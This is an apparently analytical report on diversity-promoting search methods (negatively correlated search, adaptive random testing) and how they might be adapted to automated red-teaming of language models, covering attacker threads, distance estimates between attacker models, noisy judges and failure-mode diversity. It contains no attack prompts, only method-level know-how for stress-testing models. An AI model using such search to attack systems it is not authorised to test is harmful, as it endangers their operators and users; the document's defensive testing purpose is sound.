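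Whether a thread narrows or widens its search affects how many optima the threads can reach. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) analyses a search that draws many samples per step from a Gaussian distribution. If the spread is small enough, the search cannot leave the basin it starts in, while a larger spread can carry it across a valley to another peak. A thread that rarely accepts a proposal narrows its search under the formula and settles on the nearest optimum, whereas under the explanation it would widen its search until it could escape.

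The success count includes moves that the thread accepted only because they increased its distance from the others. A thread moving away from a neighbour may therefore accept many proposals, and the formula may widen its search even though f is not improving.

### A version that follows a gradient

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021) say in *Parallel exploration via negatively correlated search* that the original method came mostly from intuition, and they raise two objections. One is that it compares individual random samples, so luck affects every decision. The other is that each thread decides using the others' current positions, which may be about to change. For example, with threads at 0, 1, 9 and 10, the two in the middle could both propose a move to 5. Either move alone would take the thread farther from its nearest neighbour, but if both threads accept, they end up in the same place.

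The replacement, Negatively Correlated Natural Evolution Strategies (NCNES), starts from a single objective for the whole set of threads. In this version, f is a score to maximise. Thread i has a Gaussian sampling distribution pᵢ with mean mᵢ, and the objective is

J = Σᵢ (expected f under pᵢ) + φ Σᵢ<ⱼ D(pᵢ, pⱼ)

The first sum measures how good the threads' next candidates are likely to be. The second adds up the distances between all pairs of threads, weighted by φ.

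The signs in the paper's formulas are inconsistent. Yang and colleagues first define a correlation C as the Bhattacharyya distance and then subtract it, so maximising the result would pull the threads together. Their later formulas for Gaussian distributions, and the algorithm itself, add the distance, which pushes the threads apart. The objective J given here follows the algorithm. It counts each pair of threads once, whereas Yang and colleagues count it twice, but this only changes what a given value of φ means.

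In each round, thread i draws μ candidates, evaluates them and uses the results to estimate which way to shift its mean. NCNES ignores correlations between variables, so the update can be written for one variable at a time. With spreads σᵢ and σⱼ, the two parts of the gradient are

score: (1/μ) Σₖ f(xₖ) (xₖ − mᵢ) / σᵢ²

distance: Σⱼ≠ᵢ (mᵢ − mⱼ) / [2(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)]

The score part moves the mean towards candidates that did well, and the distance part moves it away from the other threads' means. The thread adds the two parts, weighting the distance part by φ, and divides the sum by an estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to a change in its mean. For a Gaussian, this division is about the same as multiplying by σᵢ². The thread then moves the mean by the result times a step size that declines to zero by the end of the run.

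This correction turns an ordinary gradient into a natural gradient. Without it, the search would take huge steps when the distribution is narrow and tiny steps when it is wide. In *Natural Evolution Strategies Converge on Sphere Functions*, Schaul calls leaving it out catastrophic.

The search updates the spreads in a similar way. For two threads with equal spreads and different means, the distance part of the update always makes the distributions narrower, since narrow distributions overlap less. The threads can therefore increase the distance between them without moving their means. Two threads with means 1 apart and spreads of 0.1 have a distance of 12.5, the same as two threads with means 10 apart and spreads of 1.

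In practice, NCNES replaces the scores with weights based on rank. With 15 candidates per thread, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the best candidate gets a weight of about +0.26 and each of the bottom seven gets −0.07. This makes φ easier to set, because the scale of f no longer matters. But each thread ranks only its own candidates, so the best of them gets +0.26 even if all 15 are poor, and the score part does not move the thread out of a poor area.

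NCNES only partly resolves the two objections. Using 15 candidates reduces the effect of luck without removing it, and the distance part still contains every other thread's mean, so the threads still depend on one another. *Towards Calibrating Financial Market Simulators with High-frequency Data* (2025) offers a simpler remedy for the noise. Its variant still chooses between an old and a new distribution, but bases the choice on the expected value of f, estimated from several samples, and the distance to the other threads.

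### Nearest thread or total distance

NCS considers only the distance from a thread to its nearest neighbour, while NCNES adds up the distances between all pairs of threads. That sum can reward threads for gathering in the same place.

| Positions | Total distance | Smallest distance | Total overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10 | 25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 18.75 | 3.125 | 0.09 |

The total distance between threads can be higher when two are in exactly the same place than when all three are spread out. If two threads stay at 0 and 10, a third adds 12.5 to the total at either end but only 6.25 in the middle, where it adds the least. Under the nearest-thread rule, a duplicate that moves from 0 to 5 increases its distance to the nearest thread from 0 to 3.125.

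This happens because the distance grows with the square of the gap, so one large gap adds more to the pairwise sum than two small ones. Ten threads therefore have a higher sum when they cover just two places, with five at each end (312.5), than when they are evenly spaced (about 127).

This calculation leaves out the scores. A peak at 5 could hold a thread there if φ were small enough, and Yang and colleagues used a φ of only 0.0001, but a user who raised φ to get more variety could end up with less. One way to avoid this is to penalise the total overlap instead of rewarding the total distance. Overlap can't fall below zero, so once two threads are well apart, separating them further gains almost nothing.

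### What the method guarantees

The Bhattacharyya formula for Gaussian distributions is exact. The gradient of J is also right once its sign is corrected, and a small enough step along it increases J. NCNES follows this gradient only approximately, because it estimates the score part from a few candidates and replaces the scores with ranks.

J can increase without the search finding more optima, and it usually has no maximum. If two threads have different means, narrowing their spreads can make the distance between their distributions arbitrarily large, even if neither mean moves. As long as f is bounded, J then grows without limit. In NCNES, the declining step sizes stop the search, so where the threads finish depends partly on the step-size schedule.

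The original NCS does not guarantee that threads end up at different optima either. Suppose f equals x⁴ near 0, where it has its lowest value of zero, and has an equally good optimum at 20. One thread is at 0 and a second is at 2, and both keep a spread of 1. With λ = 1, the second thread moves whenever doing so lowers f divided by its distance from the first thread. This quantity is 16 / 0.5 = 32 at 2 and 1 / 0.125 = 8 at 1, so the second thread moves closer to the first. It continues towards 0 because f falls faster than the distance does, and it has almost no chance of jumping to 20.

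If f were x², the quantity would be 8 at both points, and the penalty would exactly cancel the advantage of being closer to the optimum. This case matters because most smooth functions behave like x² near a minimum. Even then, if the two threads had different spreads, the second term of the distance formula would favour the shared optimum. The nearest-thread rule therefore discourages duplication but does not prevent it.

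There is also no known bound on how long NCS takes. Tang and colleagues left its time complexity for later work. Existing proofs for related methods mostly concern a single search. *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy to a Critical Point* studies a search with one current solution and one proposal per round, much like an NCS thread without the penalty. It mentions an earlier result that bounds the running time on the sphere function, a simple bowl with one minimum. Schaul's proof for natural evolution strategies, the family to which NCNES belongs, also concerns sphere functions. Because these functions have only one optimum, the proofs cannot show how several threads would divide themselves among many optima.

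The closest later theory is for a method without pairwise distances. Le Minh, Arbel and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Variational Annealing for Multimodal Optimization*, combine all the search distributions into one mixture, with a weight for each, and maximise

expected score under the mixture + ω × entropy of the mixture

Entropy measures how widely the mixture spreads its probability. Unlike the sum of distances, it levels off once the threads are far apart. With equal weights, three threads at 0, 5 and 10 have about 1.1 more entropy than a single thread, while threads at 0, 0 and 10 have only about 0.6 more.

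Le Minh and colleagues lower ω gradually, so the search starts broad and then concentrates on the peaks. They prove that the ideal distribution for this objective ends up concentrated on all the highest peaks if the score function is smooth and each of those peaks is properly curved. Among these peaks, flatter ones get more probability. In one dimension, if two equally high peaks differ in curvature by a factor of four, the flatter one gets two thirds. Lower peaks get nothing in the limit, so even the ideal version would eventually drop a failure mode that scored slightly below the best.

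The proof covers the best of all possible distributions, not the mixture of Gaussians that the algorithm fits. Le Minh and colleagues expect that if there are as many Gaussians as peaks, each will settle on its own peak, but they leave the proof for later. They warn that this isn't guaranteed in practice, because Gaussians that come too close can merge on one peak and leave others undiscovered. Slowly lowering ω reduces this risk. They also typically use many more Gaussians than the peaks they expect and let some get stuck on lower peaks, which helps find good local solutions as well.

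## What optimisation and software testing show about keeping searches apart

The theory of NCS does not guarantee that its threads reach different optima, so the case for it depends on experiments. The most informative experiments compare the same search with and without the penalty, as Tang and colleagues did in the paper that introduced NCS.

### The same search with and without the penalty

Their unpenalised version, Parallel Hill-Climbing, ignores the distances between threads and evaluates proposals only by f. It has the same ten threads, Gaussian noise and rule for adjusting step sizes, so it amounts to ten independent restarts run in parallel. Tang and colleagues tested both versions on 20 standard 30-variable functions with many local optima. They did 25 runs of each, with 300,000 evaluations per run, or 30,000 per thread. They measured the gap between the best value any thread found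 and the known minimum.

By a significance test, NCS did better on 16 functions, worse on three and about the same on one. The size of the difference varied greatly between functions.

| Function | Average error, Parallel Hill-Climbing | Average error, NCS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| F25 | 1,350 | 222 | −84% |
| F12 | 7,530 | 1,570 | −79% |
| F17 | 190 | 155 | −18% |
| F10 | 96.4 | 90.3 | −6% |
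| F19 | 909 | 893 | −2% |
| F23 | 543 | 571 | +5% |
| F7 | 0.00099 | 0.0169 | 17 times as large |

F12 has several promising areas, any of which might contain the best solution, and NCS had the lowest error on it of the nine methods in the study. On F25, NCS beat Parallel Hill-Climbing by even more, but four methods without the penalty did slightly better than NCS. Much of the gap on F25 therefore comes from how badly the independent hill-climbers did.

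On F10, both versions had a standard deviation of about 18 between runs, so a difference of 6 is only slightly more than one standard error. In a rough check of all 20 functions, using the published averages and standard deviations, NCS is ahead by more than two standard errors on nine and behind by more than two on F7 and F23. Tang and colleagues' test ranks individual runs and can detect differences that don't show up in averages, so their count of 16 wins may well be right, but many of those wins are small.

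Tang and colleagues attribute the good results to functions whose optima lie far apart, and they list ten. NCS cut the error by 79% on one of these (F12), by 13 to 20% on four and by 2 or 3% on three. It made no visible difference on F24 and did slightly worse on F21. On F21, all 25 NCS runs stopped at an error of 500. Parallel Hill-Climbing, which uses independent threads, averaged 496 with a standard deviation of 18, which would happen if 24 runs stopped at 500 and one got down to about 410. If so, the independent threads once found a better solution than NCS ever did.

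The comparison also doesn't show why the penalty helped. The penalty keeps threads apart, but it also lets them accept worse solutions, which can free them from a local optimum regardless of where the other threads are. Accepting more moves also changes their step sizes. A fairer control would accept worse solutions equally often but ignore the other threads. The closest method in the study is simulated annealing, which accepts worse solutions at random and performed worse than NCS on 16 functions. However, it ran as a single thread, and its "temperature", which controls how readily it accepts a worse solution, fell below 1% of its starting value within the first 3,000 evaluations.

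For a red team, the bigger limitation is that each run was scored by the best value it found. A run in which all ten threads ended at the best optimum would score the same as one in which a single thread ended there and the other nine each found a different optimum. The evidence that NCS finds distinct optima is a plot of four threads on a two-dimensional version of F19. Each NCS thread reached its own optimum, while Parallel Hill-Climbing and two other methods converged early and left most of the space unexplored. Tang and colleagues say they saw similar behaviour on other functions, but they give no counts. On F19 in 30 dimensions, NCS improved the average error by only 2%, so even if the threads separated as well there, the separation did little to improve the best value.

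### Atari games

Yang and colleagues later applied NCS to much larger problems, using NCNES, their gradient-based version, to train a neural network with 1.7 million connection weights to play three Atari games. The game score was f. NCNES ran five threads with 15 candidates each. They compared it with the original NCS, an evolution strategy without separate threads called CES, and A3C, which trains the network by following gradients. Each method had 100 million game frames, except A3C, which had 40 million because it needs about 2.5 times as much computing time per frame.

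| Average score of three runs | NCNES | Original NCS | CES | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 22.0 | 6.7 | 14.2 | 0 |
| Beamrider | 732 | 590 | 441 | 578 |
| Enduro | 16.7 | 8.4 | 7.1 | 0 |

(The paper's own averages for NCNES on Enduro, 17.9, and A3C on Beamrider, 646.7, do not match the individual runs it reports.)

NCNES had the highest average on all three games, though on Enduro this depended heavily on one run that scored 29.8, while the other two scored 8.7 and 11.5. Yang and colleagues attribute the margin over CES to exploring in parallel, but CES also used different settings, taken from another paper. They say their experiments will show how much the diversity term contributes, but they report no run without it. Setting φ, the weight on distance, to zero would test this directly, because it would leave five independent threads.

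Settings can matter a great deal in these experiments. Plain NCS averaged 6.7 on Freeway here, but 16.5 in Zhang and colleagues' study, which used the same number of frames, six threads instead of eight, and a much larger initial spread. These changes in settings more than doubled the score, while NCNES beat CES by a factor of only 1.5.

Zhang and colleagues tested cooperative coevolution, which divides the weights into two to four random groups and searches one group at a time. Adding it to NCS raised the average score on all ten games. Both versions penalise similarity, so the gain is evidence for the grouping rather than the penalty. Their most suggestive result for the penalty is on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that CES, A3C and another gradient method scored nothing in any run. NCS averaged 2.8 and the grouped version 31.3, although each scored nothing in one of its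 three runs. The penalty may have helped the threads explore more widely, but Zhang and colleagues did not try the same threads without it.

Yang and colleagues measured how much coordination slows the search. Each thread needs the other threads' distributions to calculate the distance term, so it must wait for them. Five threads on five processor cores achieved 78 to 79% of the ideal speed-up on Freeway and Enduro but only 43% on Beamrider, because some Beamrider games last minutes and others hours. Independent restarts would not have to wait. Yang and colleagues suggest letting threads use slightly outdated distributions, which would save time but make the distances less accurate.

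### Adaptive random testing

Software testers have studied a similar question for longer. Random testing runs a program on inputs drawn independently at random, while adaptive random testing is meant to spread the inputs out. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found 140 papers on the adaptive method published between 2001 and 2017.

In its original form, the method draws several candidate inputs at random, often ten, and measures how far each is from the nearest input already tested. It runs the candidate with the largest distance and discards the rest. Like the 2015 version of NCS, it uses only the distance to the nearest neighbour. Unlike NCS, it measures distances between single inputs, not between sampling distributions, and it doesn't try to increase a score.

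The method relies on failures being clustered. Suppose a program calculates postage for parcels of up to 20 kg and gets the price wrong between 13 and 14 kg. If it works at 5 kg, it will probably work at 5.1 kg too, so the next test should go elsewhere. If the program instead fails at isolated, scattered weights, a success at 5 kg is almost no evidence about 5.1 kg, and spreading the tests out gains little. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009) cites several studies of numerical programs in which failures mostly formed continuous regions. In one of these studies, on control functions for nuclear reactors, virtually every fault produced such regions.

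Chen and colleagues also report an experiment on 12 numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors. In most cases, adaptive random testing needed 30 to 50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure. They say that a tester wants to find as many distinct faults as possible, but this measure counts only the tests needed to find the first failure.

### A limit on what spreading can achieve

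Other ways of spreading tests evenly also saved at most about half the tests that random testing needs. Chen and Merkel (2008) explain why in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*. They imagine a tester who knows the size, shape and orientation of the failure region but considers every location equally likely. The best strategy is to test a regular grid of points, in any order, and even this needs, on average, at least half as many tests as random testing.

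The postage program shows where the half comes from. The faulty range covers one twentieth of the possible weights, so random testing needs 20 tests on average. A tester who tries 0.5 kg, 1.5 kg and so on up to 19.5 kg will hit the fault exactly once. The hit is equally likely to come on any of the 20 tests, so the average is 10.5. No other plan does better, because each test can rule out at most one twentieth of the possible locations.

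The same reasoning limits how many distinct faults a tester can find by spreading tests out. Suppose each fault causes failures in its own region, covering a share θ of the inputs, and the regions' locations are unknown and unrelated. After n tests, the chance of having found a given fault is at most nθ, however the tester spreads the tests, compared with 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ for random testing. The ratio between these is largest when n = 1/θ, when the grid is certain to have found the fault and random testing has about a 63% chance. On average, then, spreading can find at most 58% more distinct faults than the same number of random tests, and the possible gain is usually smaller.

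It is much smaller for the invented target with five failure modes, on which ten independent restarts found 2.7 modes on average. Spreading the ten starting points as well as possible, without changing each one's chance of falling in each basin, raises the expected number to at most 1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 3.0. A penalty can do better than that only if it uses information about where the basins are, for example by driving a thread out of a basin where another has already settled. NCS attempts this, unlike methods that only spread out the starting points, because its threads respond to each other throughout the search.

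The limit is an average over all possible locations, so a method can do better or worse than it on a particular fault. In *On the statistical properties of the F-measure*, Chen, Kuo and Merkel found in simulations that, in the worst case, the number of tests to the first failure had almost exactly the same distribution as in random testing.

### The cost of measuring distances

Halving the number of tests is worthwhile only if choosing them takes little computation. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, argue that it usually doesn't. They made small changes to programs' code to create 3,727 faulty versions, and ran nearly ten trillion tests. They also object that earlier studies used simulations or programs that failed unrealistically often, which made the first failure easy to reach before many distance calculations were needed.

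*Adaptive Random Testing with Q-grams* (Biagiola, Feldt and Tonella, 2024) describes Arcuri and Briand's best-known example, a program that classifies triangles. One mutant of the program failed on about 15 in every million inputs. Random testing found a failure in 10.3 milliseconds on average, while adaptive random testing took 47.7 minutes. The number of tests did not differ significantly, so the distance calculations had no benefit in this case.

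Even if adaptive random testing had halved the number of tests, from 66,000 to about 33,000, the distance calculations would not have been worthwhile. With ten candidates per test, each compared with every earlier test, it would need about 5.5 billion distance calculations to save 33,000 runs of the program. That would save time only if running the program took more than 165,000 times as long as calculating one distance, which Arcuri and Briand considered very unlikely.

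They also looked at small test sets of 15 to 50 inputs, for which distances take little time to compute. Adaptive random testing was then more likely than random testing to find a failure, but the probability was low for both. Because of the limit on spreading, adaptive random testing can improve only slightly on random testing. For a fault that affects 15 inputs in a million, 50 tests have at most a 0.075% chance on average of finding it, and random testing already comes very close to that.

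The argument about overhead also applies beyond this one method. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* models an ideal systematic tester that learns from every test but has to spend time on analysis. If the time per test exceeds a certain limit, random testing is more efficient than even this ideal tester.

### Replies and a cheaper method

Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, defended ARTOO, a version of adaptive random testing for object-oriented programs, against criticism from Arcuri and Briand. Meyer agreed with them that a testing method should be judged by how many faults it finds in a given time, not by how many tests it needs. The original ARTOO paper had already reported that the method took 1.6 times as long as random testing to find the first fault.

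But Meyer rejected the evidence from mutants. Meyer argued that changing a plus to a minus, for example, produces an error that simple checks catch, whereas the important faults come from mistakes in a programmer's reasoning. Meyer's group tested only released software with real faults. The objection also applies to some of the evidence for adaptive random testing, since Chen and colleagues' 12 programs had inserted errors. It does not affect the arithmetic of the distance calculations, which is the same for real faults.

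Supporters of the method have since tried to reduce the computation it requires. In *A Cost-Effective Random Testing Method for Programs with Non-Numeric Inputs*, Barus, Chen and colleagues developed a version whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tests, but a tester must divide the inputs into suitable categories by hand. *A revisit of three studies related to random testing (2015)* still defends the general idea, calling diversity one of the most important concepts in software testing.

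Biagiola and colleagues' method avoids comparing each candidate with every earlier test. It keeps a running count of how often each short sequence, such as a pair of adjacent letters, has occurred in earlier tests, and picks the candidate that would make these counts most even. In a simulation with a function that recognises palindromes, it needed about 6,200 tests to find a fault affecting 15 inputs in a million, compared with 64,000 for random testing. It still took longer than random testing overall, because the function runs in microseconds. With a 10-millisecond delay added to each test, the method found the fault in 42 minutes and random testing took 101.

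The tenfold saving in tests far exceeds the twofold limit on the average saving, probably because favouring varied letter pairs happened to favour the inputs on which this function failed. Other faults might therefore show a smaller saving or none. With a fault affecting one input in a hundred, the method needed 123 tests, against 100 for random testing.

Biagiola and colleagues then tested six web applications, with five eight-hour runs per method. They counted how many of the possible transitions between pages each method reached.

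| Average per run | Random testing | Distance to earlier tests | Sequence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to choose a test | 0.02 s | 16.7 s | 0.51 s |
| Tests run | 3,877 | 1,162 | 3,807 |
| Transitions reached | 83.4% | 82.1% | 86.4% |
| Transitions that no other method reached | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1.70 |

Biagiola and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which sequence counts found about four times as many unique transitions as random testing. That is 1.3 more per run, in applications with an average of 74 transitions. The gain came from the four applications that had transitions random testing never reached in five runs. On the two simplest applications, random testing had the highest coverage, though the difference was not significant. The study shows that spreading helps a tester reach more parts of a program, but because it counted transitions rather than faults, it does not show that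 spreading finds more kinds of failure.

The older distance method reached almost as many transitions as random testing using fewer than a third as many tests. Its tests were individually more useful, but choosing them took over three quarters of its time.

### When spreading out pays

Results in both fields suggest that spreading searches out helps when the targets are hard to hit by chance and lie in a few separate areas. The clearest cases are F12, where independent hill-climbers often settled in the wrong area, and the web applications with transitions that random testing missed. Independent searches find common failures anyway, and knowing where earlier searches have been doesn't help much when failures are scattered singly. For a red team, the size of the rarer failure modes is what matters, because a target may fail often and still have modes that almost no search reaches.

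The number of distances a search has to calculate depends on what it compares. NCS compares only the current threads with one another, which in Tang and colleagues' experiments took at most 18 distances per evaluation, however long the search had been running. Adaptive random testing with ten candidates would need an average of 1.5 million per test over 300,000 tests. But because NCS stores only where its threads are now, a thread can search an area that another has already explored and left.

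Language models are slower to run than the triangle program, so the time spent computing distances is easier to justify. Suppose a red team sends 1,000 test prompts, choosing each from ten candidates by comparing them with the prompts already sent. This takes about five million distance calculations. If spreading the prompts out halves the number needed, it saves 1,000 queries, so it saves time overall as long as a query takes more than 5,000 times as long as a distance calculation. If a query takes one second, each distance calculation must take less than 200 microseconds.

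However, this leaves out the computation needed to write the candidates. Generating random inputs to a program takes almost none, but a red team's attacker is itself a language model. If writing a prompt and getting an answer each take one unit of computation, 2,000 independent prompts take 4,000 units. Choosing each of 1,000 prompts from ten candidates takes 10,000 units for writing and 1,000 for answers. The spread-out search therefore uses half as many target queries but nearly three times as much total computation. NCS avoids this waste because it evaluates every candidate it generates.

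All of these calculations assume a meaningful distance, which Chen and colleagues say should estimate how likely two inputs are to fail in the same way. If the distance is uninformative, they say, the method amounts to random testing with extra computation. Ordinary distance often works for numerical programs because similar numbers usually lead to similar calculations. For other programs, Chen and colleagues suggest counting the categories in which two inputs differ. Their example is a program that recognises objects by shape, basic colour and whether they are larger than one cubic metre. A light-red sphere of 3.2 m³ and a deep-blue sphere of 2.7 m³ differ in only one category, colour. To define these categories, the tester must already know which properties affect the program's behaviour.

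## What is lost when the search space is prompts

In its published applications, NCS searches over lists of numbers, such as the positions of an antenna's elements or the weights of a neural network. Searches of arXiv and the wider web found no published use of NCS itself on language-model prompts. Anyone who wants to use it for red-teaming therefore has to adapt it part by part, and several parts have no good equivalent for prompts.

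### Attackers as threads

There are two natural ways to turn a thread into an attacker. A thread can hold a prompt that a language model rewrites. Its sampling distribution is then the model's probability of writing each possible new version, and the thread moves by adopting one. Or each thread can be an attacker with its own weights. Its sampling distribution is then its probability of writing each possible prompt, and it moves when training changes the weights.

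| NCS for numerical variables | Red-teaming |
|---|---|
| Current solution | Current prompt, or the attacker's current weights |
| Gaussian noise around the solution | A language model writing text token by token |
| Spread σ | No direct equivalent |
| Exact formula for the distance | An estimate from sampled texts |
| Value of f | The judge's verdict on an answer that may vary |

*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) comes close to the rewriting version, though it produces maths questions for training a model. It keeps a batch of questions, and a language model proposes a structurally different version of each, for example by inverting the task. A proposal always replaces the current question if it scores better; otherwise the probability of replacement falls as the drop in score grows (37% for a drop of 0.1). The score includes penalties for repetition, which favours questions that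 differ from one another. But these penalties apply to the questions themselves, whereas NCS compares what the threads are likely to write next.

The attackers that Li and colleagues train are the nearest equivalent to threads with their own weights. However, the attackers are trained one after another, so each new one has to avoid earlier ones that no longer change.

### Measuring the distance between attackers

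No formula gives the exact distance between two attackers that write text, because their overlap is a sum over every text that either might write. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the same problem for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. There are infinitely many possible texts, so researchers estimate the sum from samples. The simplest estimate varies so much that it can be negative, although the true value never is.

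Tang and colleagues suggested using sampling to estimate the distance between two attackers when there is no formula for it. Counting how often both write the same prompt would not work, because long texts almost never match exactly. The estimated overlap would be zero, and every pair of attackers would seem infinitely far apart.

A better method is available if the models report the probability of any given text. If the two attackers write text x with probabilities p(x) and q(x), the average of √(q(x)/p(x)) over texts from the first attacker is an estimate of the overlap. Provided that the first attacker could write anything the second could, the general variance formula in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives a variance of

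(1 − overlap²) / M

for M sampled texts. This is small enough when the overlap is large, but between long texts the overlap can be tiny.

Take two attackers that choose between the same two synonyms, one with equal chances and the other using the first synonym 80% of the time. Their overlap on that choice is about 0.95. If each of 100 tokens involves a choice like this, and the choices are independent, the overlaps multiply:

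0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

The Bhattacharyya distance is then 5.1, the same as for two Gaussian threads more than six spreads apart. Both attackers can produce the same ideas, yet by this measure they are almost completely separate. Estimating an overlap this small with a 10% standard error would take nearly three million sampled texts.

Under the same assumptions, the distance doubles if both attackers write prompts twice as long, so a penalty on similarity could just make them wordier. Dividing the distance by prompt length would remove that incentive, but not the incentive to use different words.

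Real tokens are not independent. If the first choice determined all the later ones, as a choice between British and American spelling might, the overlap would stay at 0.95 for text of any length. The figure of 0.006 shows how quickly the overlap can fall, but two real attackers may overlap much more.

Amini and colleagues make the KL estimate more reliable by averaging over all possible next tokens at each position, instead of using only the token the model chose. This works because the KL divergence is a sum of contributions from successive tokens. The method does not carry over directly to the overlap, which is an average of products. Li and colleagues avoid the overlap, since their penalty needs only the probability that the earlier attackers would have written a given prompt. This probability is much easier to calculate, but it still depends on the prompt's wording.

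### Controlling the size of a step

A language model that rewrites prompts has no setting comparable to an NCS thread's spread σ. *EvoMO-SR* (2026), which evolves formulas to fit data, uses a language model to refine them and reports that there is "no control over the result" because the model may add, delete or change terms. In a comparison on two datasets, the model's proposals still led to more accurate formulas than standard random changes did.

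*Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models* (2024) explores instructions that ask a model to change code by an exact percentage, from 2% to 40%. A red team could give similar instructions for prompts, but the percentage would measure the change in the text, not in the target's answer. A one-word edit can completely change the answer, while a thorough rewording may leave it the same.

This undermines the one-fifth success rule, which shortens a thread's steps when few proposals succeed. The rule assumes that solutions close to a good one are likely to be good too. *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering* (Hintze, 2025) tested a similar assumption using prompts that asked a model to find errors in statements. Among 1,024 prompts built from one template, the correlation between two prompts' performance fell smoothly as the embedding distance between them grew,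 which fits the rule's assumption. Among 1,000 prompts generated for variety, the correlation peaked at an intermediate distance, so the shortest steps would not have been the most predictable.

Hintze's result is weak evidence about one-word edits because the varied prompts were all at least 0.1 apart in embedding distance. The prompts were also task instructions rather than attacks, and Tava's attacks did show some similarity between neighbours.

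Language models also tend to propose the same things repeatedly. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a model altered a program 300 times in succession in each of 150 chains, and 71% of the chains contained fewer than 100 different programs. The number depended heavily on the instructions. One of the most repetitive sets of instructions yielded fewer than 10 different programs, while one of the least repetitive yielded more than 250, about as many as random editing.

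The original NCS would be more limited with prompts, because its penalty only affects which proposals a thread accepts. Gaussian noise can in principle reach any point, but a model may almost never propose a certain kind of prompt. In that case, changing the acceptance rule will not lead the thread to those prompts, though changing the model's instructions might.

### Unreliable scores

Shelar and Desell (2026) point out in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* that the same prompt can draw different responses depending on the target's decoding settings. Judges also make mistakes. NCS does not re-evaluate a thread's current solution, so a lucky score remains until the thread moves to another solution.

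If the judge wrongly records a failure for 2% of harmless answers, a thread that sends 100 prompts into an area with no real failures has an 87% chance of at least one false positive. A similarity penalty makes this worse if it drives threads out of areas where real failures are common, because a larger share of the failures they record will be false positives.

A yes-or-no verdict also breaks the NCS acceptance rule. NCS minimises f, so a successful attack would score 0 and a miss 1. After the first success, the best score so far is 0. With λ = 1, a thread then accepts any success if its current prompt missed, and rejects any miss if its current prompt succeeded, however far the miss would take it from the other threads. If the current and new prompts both missed, only distance matters, and if both succeeded, the rule divides zero by zero. NCS therefore never trades quality against distance.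 A graded score would restore the trade-off, as would a success rate over several attempts, though the success rate requires more queries.

### From prompts to failure modes

Making attackers' prompts different would not necessarily make them find different failures, even with a perfect distance measure and a perfect judge. Many prompts lead to the same failure mode, so two attackers can write entirely different prompts and find the same failure.

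Let p(x) and q(x) again be the probabilities with which two attackers write prompt x, and let each prompt lead to one outcome z, which is either a particular failure mode or no failure. P(z) is the sum of p(x) over all prompts that lead to z, and Q(z) is the corresponding sum of q(x). For each outcome, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ √(p(x) q(x)) ≤ √(P(z) Q(z))

where the sum covers the prompts that lead to z. Adding up over all outcomes shows that the attackers' outcomes overlap at least as much as their prompts do. A larger overlap means a smaller Bhattacharyya distance, so

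D(P, Q) ≤ D(p, q)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Applying the same mapping to two distributions "can only make the distributions more similar" (*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again*, 2019). *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves the inequality for Rényi divergences, a family of measures of the difference between distributions. One member of the family is twice the Bhattacharyya distance (*On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities*, 2015).

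The inequality still holds when the outcome is partly random, as when the target samples its answers. But both attackers have to face the same target and judge. If the target learns between rounds, the inequality does not apply when comparing outcomes from different rounds.

The distance between prompts is therefore an upper limit on the distance between failures. Attackers with the same distribution of prompts will have the same distribution of failures, so some separation between prompts is necessary. But it is not sufficient, as three threads testing the calendar assistant show.

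Thread A asks only about Islamic dates, in English, and thread B asks only about market days, in Hausa. All their questions fail because of badly cut dates. Their prompts never coincide, so the distance between their prompts is infinite, but the distance between their failures is zero. Thread C writes the same prompts as A 90% of the time, and in the other 10% it finds the stale-year failure. The overlap between A and C is √0.9, or about 0.95, so the distance between them is about 0.05 for both prompts and failures. A penalty on prompts similar to A's would push C to change but not B, even though only C has found a failure that A has not.

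Comparing prompts by their embeddings instead of their wording solves some of the problem. But prompts with almost identical embeddings may fail for different reasons, so the data-processing inequality gives no upper limit here. Shelar and Desell likewise warn that measuring how much two prompts differ does not establish that the target behaves differently.

They also found that the grouping depends heavily on the measure. They clustered the same 3,139 red-teaming prompts in two ways, with settings chosen for each. Embedding distance produced 167 groups, and the largest contained 14% of the grouped prompts. A measure based on whether one prompt implies the other produced 10 groups, and the largest contained 96%. Two prompts in different groups under one measure may therefore be in the same group under the other.

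### Searching over numbers instead

A red team could keep more of NCS by searching over numbers that control what an attacker writes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*, evolve prompt embeddings, sets of about 32,000 numbers that steer a language model without changing its weights. Such a space would allow Gaussian noise, an adjustable step size and an exact distance, although the paper does not use NCS. Searching over the attacker's own weights would also allow all three in principle.

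The exact distance would then be even less closely related to the failures. The numbers determine which prompts the attacker is likely to write, and the prompts lead to failures, so the data-processing inequality applies twice. Distances also add up over dimensions, so with 32,000 numbers, one step of Gaussian noise puts a distance of about 4,000 between a thread's old and new sampling distributions, even if the prompts hardly change.

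### A version that compares failures

The data-processing argument is a reason to measure the distance between the failures that different threads find. Suppose a labeller (a person or a language model) sorts each thread's failures into three failure modes.

| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Distance from thread 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Thread 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
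| Thread 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.86 |

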